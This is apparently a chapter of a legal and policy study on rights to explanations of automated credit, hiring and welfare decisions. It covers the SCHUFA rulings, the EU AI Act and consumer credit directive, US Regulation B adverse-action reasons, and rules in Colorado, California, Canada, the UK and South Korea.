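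Because of the word "solely", it mattered whether Uber's employees had really reviewed its drivers' cases. The word also gave credit bureaus a reason not to explain the logic behind their scores. SCHUFA, the best-known German bureau, calculates scores and sends them to banks, phone companies and landlords. Blasek (2025) depicts the result as a loop. A refused customer asks the bank, which tells her nothing about the score. She then asks SCHUFA, which says it made no automated decision itself and so does not have to explain the logic to her. It gives her only general information about how it calculates scores.

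The CJEU ruled on this on 7 December 2023, in a case brought by someone who had been refused a loan. According to cep's *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, the court held that calculating a score can already be a decision of the kind that Article 22 prohibits in principle, if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) explain that a narrower reading would let companies get around the law when several of them share the work, leaving a gap in people's protection. A poor SCHUFA score also led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

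The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that knows the model. A bank that receives only a score could do little more than guess at the reasons, and its guess might well be plausible but wrong. But the duty depends on whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, which is a matter of degree, and a customer rarely knows how the bank used it. German courts then disagreed about how a customer should prove that the bank relied on the score strongly enough.

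### What SCHUFA must explain

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, decided four cases on what an explanation must contain under European law. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023 a man received a letter with a table of every score SCHUFA had sent out about him in the previous twelve months. The table rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "--". The probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in reports to the same bank, and the letter gave no reason for the difference.

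A court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell a claimant, among other things, how it weighted the criteria that affected his score most. SCHUFA appealed. The Federal Court set aside the orders against SCHUFA in all four cases and sent the cases back, but its reasoning was much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

If a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weights the types of data. A list of ratings from "++" to "--" isn't enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for one bank. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, stresses that SCHUFA can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret. In 2014 the same court had treated the weighting as a business secret.

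The customer also gets help with the proof. She only has to show that SCHUFA sent a company her score and that the company made an adverse decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. Six regional appeal courts had demanded more proof. SCHUFA argued that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness for themselves, but the Federal Court answered that this duty does not show how much weight a score has in practice. That seems right, given how readily people in the hiring and lending experiments followed a recommendation.

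SCHUFA's main victory is that it doesn't have to explain a score to someone the score hasn't harmed. Each claimant also had a "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for the person's own information and never sends to anyone else. If that is true, SCHUFA doesn't have to explain the base score.

The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier proof but calls the other part of the ruling a fatal change of direction. People can find out how the scoring system works only after they have lost the loan or the flat. They can still see their own data at any time and correct an old debt before they apply, but they can't learn beforehand how much that debt matters. The GDPR's wording would have allowed a more generous reading, because it requires information about the logic "at least" in cases under Article 22. Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer note that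 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reads the requirement as covering all profiling, though others dispute this.

The Dresden court must now determine whether each score was decisive and whether SCHUFA ever passed on the base scores. The claimants must also reword two requests that the Federal Court found too vague. One asked for the criteria that influence the score "most strongly". Shanklin and colleagues showed that different ways of measuring influence can rank different factors first, so the claimants would do well to specify which measure they mean.

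The dispute concerns an old scoring method. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been moving to a score with twelve criteria, which it advertises as more transparent. Blasek counted more than 250 behind the old industry scores. If SCHUFA publishes the points for each of the twelve answers and a bank publishes its cut-off, a customer could check a refusal like the scorecard lender's and would know more than the court requires SCHUFA to tell her.

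Germany also has a new law on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) explains that it creates a further exception to the ban in Article 22. Any use of personal data still needs a legal basis elsewhere in the GDPR. The exception shouldn't weaken the right to an explanation, because the Federal Court held that this right doesn't depend on whether the automated decision was lawful.

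### When a person makes the decision

Article 22 doesn't apply if a loan officer makes a real decision and treats the score as only one consideration. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases. The table compares their rules with the GDPR's.

| Rule | Who explains, and to whom | What the explanation is about | How clear it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company that makes the automated decision, to the person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied | Concise and intelligible |
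| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | The lender, to the applicant | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision | Clear and comprehensible |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's supplier, to the organisation that uses it | What the output means and how to use it | Enough to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system, to the person affected | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful |

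The 2023 consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026. The German law implementing it, discussed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), also introduced the new rule on scoring. Under Article 18(8) of the directive, an applicant can ask for an explanation whenever the credit check "involves" automated processing. She doesn't have to show that software decided alone or that her score was decisive. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

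The directive expressly requires an intelligible explanation. Although it doesn't contain the words "actually applied", a lender must know how a score affected a decision to describe that effect truthfully. The lender needs to know the threshold if the refusal was fully automated, or whether the loan officer would have decided differently without the score if she made the decision. Few officers could say, unless they had written down a provisional decision before seeing the score. Górski reads the directive as requiring a legal justification as well as a technical explanation, and the right to a review of the decision partly supports this reading.

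The directive doesn't cover mortgages or most loans above 100,000 euros. CK's phone contract would probably fall outside it too, because paying monthly for a continuing service doesn't normally count as credit.

### The AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. It lists many of the uses in this dispute as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring, deciding on public benefits and helping judges apply the law.

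Article 13 of the AI Act requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It doesn't require an interpretable model. The instructions must describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier might argue that it has nothing to describe if its system lacks this ability, but an output that no user can interpret would still breach the main requirement. Article 13 doesn't directly entitle the applicant to any information.

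Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. An explanation doesn't guarantee that understanding, as the clinicians with the highlighted X-rays showed.

Article 86 gives a person the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision it made on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have significantly affected her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a human made the decision.

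Article 86 requires an accurate account of the procedure more clearly than it requires one of the model. If software flagged a welfare application and a caseworker then decided, the office would have to say so. The "main elements of the decision" could be the caseworker's own grounds, such as an undeclared bank account. On that reading, the claimant learns that a model had a role but not what made it flag her. On a broader reading, the main factors behind the flag are also elements of the decision, at least if the caseworker relied on the flag. The wording allows either reading, but the broader one serves the claimant better because the narrower one would let an office conceal a bad score by citing a respectable reason.

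Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. People refused a consumer loan will mostly rely on the credit directive, and people refused by software alone will rely on the GDPR. Article 86 therefore matters most to job applicants and benefit claimants when a person made the final decision.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies and authorities weren't ready, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable for high-risk systems would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros.

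The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the final version on 29 June 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this version postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and hiring, and leaves the Act's general starting date unchanged. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

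Article 86 may have very little to apply to in practice before December 2027, for two reasons. First, it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the deferred Section 1. One could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already exists. The second reason, the transition rule for existing systems, is harder to answer. As first enacted, the rule applies "this Regulation", not just the duties in Chapter III, to operators of high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if those systems later change significantly in design. The amendment moves the cut-off for existing systems to the new date. Any credit or hiring system in use today will be an existing system on 2 December 2027, so its users can argue that Article 86 doesn't bind them yet, and may never bind them if they don't significantly change the design.

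A claimant could reply that lawmakers would have listed her right with the deferred sections if they had wanted to delay it. Even if she wins that argument, the organisation may struggle to give her an explanation, since its supplier doesn't yet have to provide the information that Article 13 requires.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The November 2025 package contains a separate proposal to amend the GDPR. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The amended article would instead state when organisations may make such decisions, and would keep the same three grounds. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

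The last change is the important one because it would make the contract exception easier to use. A customer can now argue that software didn't need to refuse her loan, because banks managed with loan officers for a long time. The amendment would remove that argument. She could still demand human intervention and contest the result, and she would keep the right to an explanation that CK won. Niestadt reports that civil society groups and trade unions had warned against reopening the GDPR at all. The old version is still the law, and the German authorities treated Article 22 as a ban with exceptions in their decision of 26 November 2026.

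### Models that courts have ruled out

In CK's case, the CJEU accepted that companies may use complicated models but required them to explain what they do. Two other rulings exclude some models altogether.

The CJEU's judgment of 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19 concerns an EU directive on airline passengers. Airlines send booking data to a police unit, whose software compares the data with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An officer then reviews each match. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

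The CJEU held that "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Going beyond the wording of the directive, it added that such technology is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. The officer's review could then become pointless, and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court, for instance as discriminatory. That review mattered because in 2018 and 2019 it had shown that at least five out of six people the software identified were false matches.

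France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar result on 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. It upheld, with conditions, a new law that let public authorities base some individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The authority must control the algorithm and how it develops, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also can't rely solely on an algorithm whose working principles it has to keep secret for reasons such as national defence.

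| | Passenger data | French Constitutional Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Police units that screen air passengers | French public authorities |
| What is ruled out | Self-learning systems that change their criteria or weights without human review | Algorithms that revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval |
| Does it apply if a person reviews the result? | Yes | No, only if the algorithm is the sole basis |

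Neither ruling bans all machine learning. Most models in this debate learn during training and then stay fixed until someone trains a new version. A welfare office that froze a neural network, tested it and approved it could say that the network doesn't revise its own rules. The office would still struggle to give the detailed explanation the Council demands, for the same reasons as before. The CJEU's remark about opacity also applies equally to a frozen network. A court that took the remark seriously could exclude many more models than the holding does, but so far the remark is only a supporting argument in a case about airline passengers.

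The two courts also require different amounts of detail. The French authority must explain its decision in detail, whereas Dun & Bradstreet would not meet the European court's standard if it described every step. One can reconcile the rulings by saying that the detail should concern the person's own case, but a long, precise letter would suit the French one better.

### Can one letter be both faithful and short?

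A faithful explanation of a scorecard with three items is short. It gets longer when the effect of one item depends on another. Twelve items form 66 pairs that could interact (12 × 11 / 2), and 250 items form 31,125, not counting combinations of three or more. A customer can read a letter that describes the two or three most important interactions in her own case. If the score depended on hundreds of small interactions, that letter would leave out most of what determined it.

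The CJEU requires companies to describe what they actually did and to be concise, and it doesn't accept complexity as an excuse. A strict reading would require a company that can't do both to change its model. Rudin would support that change, which might reduce predictive accuracy. But the court doesn't seem to intend such a drastic result, since it is willing to accept a counterfactual as an explanation. Judges will more probably tolerate omissions as long as the letter is true and lets the customer dispute the decision. They will then have to decide which omissions are acceptable, and a company's choice of explanation method can determine what it leaves out.

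Even a perfect explanation may leave out what the customer most wants to know. One request in the SCHUFA cases was for the "Aussagekraft" of a score, meaning how informative it is about the person. The Federal Court held that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to information about a scoring model's scientific soundness. Under the law as Pfitzer's client-facing summary describes it, a customer can therefore learn that her frequent moves counted against her, but not whether people who move a lot repay less often.

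CK's case also shows that an explanation may not settle whether a decision was lawful. The expert gave her date of birth, address and sex as examples of data that might have been used to calculate her score. She could learn from a full explanation that her sex had lowered it. But equal treatment law determines whether a company may lower a customer's score for that reason, and she would need to bring a different claim to find out.

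## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general right to an explanation like the one CK won in Europe, but its lenders have had to give reasons for decades. Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* reflects the view that an applicant can do more with a specific reason, such as a recent change of job, than with a statement that she didn't meet the lender's standards.

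### The factors actually scored

The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A refusal letter must give the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet internal policies. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

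This rules out Ana's letter, which cited the debt limit when her postcode had counted most. If the lender had automatically refused her because of the limit, it would have had to cite the limit.

The commentary also covers loan officers. When an officer decides from the file, the stated reasons must be things she actually reviewed. When an application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score, so an officer can't substitute her own. When the score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and her review.

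A lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A letter can meet all these requirements and still leave the applicant unable to work out how the stated reasons led to the refusal.

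### Two averages, two letters

For credit scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender can choose the items on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or those on which they fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 60 and an applicant gets 45. The brackets show how far she fell below each average.

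| Item | Her points | Maximum | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 30 | 20 (10) | 16 (6) |
| Payment record | 20 | 40 | 21 (1) | 33 (13) |
| Time in job | 10 | 20 | 14 (4) | 12 (2) |
| Time at address | 5 | 10 | 6 (1) | 8 (3) |
| Total | 45 | 100 | 61 (16) | 69 (24) |

People who only just pass tend to have blemished payment records, which they make up for with income and steady jobs. Compared with them, the applicant's main problem is her income, followed by her time in her job. Compared with everyone, it is her payment record, followed by her income.

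A letter with two reasons would therefore omit her payment record under the first method, even though a perfect record would have raised her total to 65, enough for a loan. The maximum score for time in her job would have raised her total only to 55. The lender could list all four items here, but listing every item doesn't work for a model with hundreds.

The commentary also says that a lender may not omit any principal reason. This doesn't help her much, because the choice of method determines which reasons count as principal.

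For a scorecard that adds up points, both methods are equivalent to SHAP with different comparison groups. Each item's SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the group's average for that item. The official guidance thus lets lenders choose a comparison population, a freedom that Bordt and colleagues thought a dishonest lender could exploit. The commentary also accepts other methods whose results are "substantially similar", but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a model with interactions, which has no fixed number of points for each item.

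### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that the law doesn't permit lenders to use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A strict reading would have pushed some lenders towards the interpretable models that Rudin recommends.

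A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Ticking the closest reason isn't enough if it is inaccurate. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an acceptable reason, even if the lender believes that people in that profession earn less. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

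On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB says that it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. It alleges that much of the withdrawn guidance misread the law, but doesn't say this about either circular specifically.

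The withdrawal didn't remove the duty. The 2023 circular said that such documents impose no legal requirements, and the phrase "actually considered or scored" comes from the commentary, which the CFPB was still publishing in August 2026. State attorneys general and other regulators can enforce the act, and a refused applicant can sue. A lender can now argue more easily that it isn't required to validate its SHAP charts, but it would still have to explain how an unchecked approximation "accurately describes" the factors the lender considered or scored.

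In November 2025, the CFPB also proposed changes to Regulation B that the law firm Krieg DeVault's *Significant Reg. B Changes on the Horizon* calls sweeping. The proposal mainly concerns matters other than refusal letters. One part would end liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for lending policies that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate, which would remove one legal reason for lenders to compare results across groups.

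### Scores that teachers couldn't check

Outside credit, government employees can sometimes rely on the Constitution, which bars the state from taking away certain interests without due process. Houston's school district rated teachers with a system from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. SAS kept the details of the calculation secret, and the teachers' union sued.

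In May 2017, federal judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go to trial in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. The teachers had general information about how their scores were calculated, but neither they nor their expert could recalculate them. Correcting one teacher's data could change other teachers' scores, so the district didn't rerun the analysis whenever someone found a mistake. Smith thought that if a public employer's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the employer should give up the policy of using it, and the supplier should keep its trade secrets.

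He rejected the teachers' other main argument, that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for decisions. On this view, a government may use a crude measure, but the people it fires must be able to check whether it applied the measure correctly. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

The teachers were asking for something close to derivability, which Regulation B doesn't require. The case is a weak precedent because it never reached a final judgment. Such a claim is also easier to win when the score alone can get someone fired than when, as in *Loomis*, a judge can cite other grounds for the decision.

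### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. The new law covers decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

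The law applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a decision, even if a human makes the final decision. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language to the person affected. It must also explain how to find out which system it used and what types and sources of personal data went into the system. The person affected can have false data corrected, though not predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

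The statute requires that the human reviewer have access to the principal factors behind the output and not simply default to it. The person whose case is being decided has no right to those factors, and the organisation doesn't have to give her reasons.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would fill this gap by requiring disclosure of the principal reasons, any inferences behind them, and any score. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit because a model has scored her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to tell her the score and that it was based on her rental history and credit score. She still couldn't work out why they produced a score of 82, but she would know which records to check.

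According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), if an employer cannot get such reasons from its supplier, the tool would be unusable for employment decisions in Colorado. The withdrawn 2022 circular applied the same reasoning to credit.

Whether the attorney general can add this duty is debatable. The statute authorises rules on how to describe the data and the system's role, but doesn't mention reasons. However, its list of possible rules isn't exhaustive, and it says people should get "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. The attorney general's office published an interim draft in October and must adopt final rules by 1 January. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objects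 that several provisions still go beyond the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

Colorado's new law also drops a duty that didn't depend on explanations, the 2024 act's requirement to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

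California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The rules are part of the regulations under the state's consumer privacy act and cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is not covered if a person who understands the output considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A lender whose loan officer meets these conditions would therefore fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's.

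Where California's rules apply, a person can ask how the system processed her information to produce its output about her, and how the business used that output. This is more specific than a general description of the system, though the business can withhold trade secrets. She can also opt out of the automated decision, unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that let her appeal to a human who can overturn the result, and another is for some hiring and admissions systems, if they work for their purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. Credit applicants may gain little from these rights, because the privacy act exempts much of the data that lenders hold under federal financial privacy law.

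### Canada, the United Kingdom and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, not private lenders. A department must explain how and why it reached a decision, including the system's role and the main factors. The directive grades systems by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, the department must explain every refusal, and a human must make the final decision. The department must also tell people how they can challenge the result.

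The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of the GDPR's Article 22. Organisations can now make significant decisions by software alone in most cases, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or religion. They must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The UK has kept the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts don't have to follow the European court's ruling that this means information about the procedure "actually applied".

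South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for assessing loan and job applicants, must have a plan for explaining, as far as is technically feasible, the result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training. The act doesn't give refused applicants a right to a new decision. To seek one, they have to use the country's data protection law, which lets people object to some fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation.

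### What the rules ask for

The table sorts these rules by what they require. It leaves out general discrimination law, which applies alongside them.

| Rule | Actual factors in the case | General account of the system | Human review | Testing of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colorado statute | No, but the August draft rules would add them | Its role and the types of data | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No |
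| California | Partly, through how it processed the person's data | Yes | As one alternative to an opt-out | For some hiring and admissions systems |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | For higher-impact decisions | Yes, for bias before launch |
| UK | Not expressly | Yes | Yes, on request | No |
| South Korea | Main criteria, if feasible | Yes | Human oversight of the system | No |

Requiring disclosure of the actual factors responds most directly to the gap between reasons and output, because it makes a plausible but false reason unlawful. It still doesn't let people derive the output from the stated reasons. Among the American examples, plaintiffs sought that only in the Houston case, and meeting their demand would have required either a much simpler score or the release of SAS's method.

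A general account is compatible with almost any individual result. Someone who learns that a lender's system considers income, debts and payment history still doesn't know which of them counted against her, or whether the system made a mistake.

Human review and outcome testing also leave a gap between the stated reasons and the model's output. A reviewer can replace the output with a decision based on her own reasons, but only if she is willing to disagree with it, as Colorado's definition requires. Testing can expose discrimination, but it doesn't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

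The rules also differ on models that are too complicated to explain. South Korea's feasibility clause weakens the duty to explain for the models whose stated reasons account least for their output. Regulation B has no such exception, so under American credit law, the difficulty of explaining a model does not excuse the lender.
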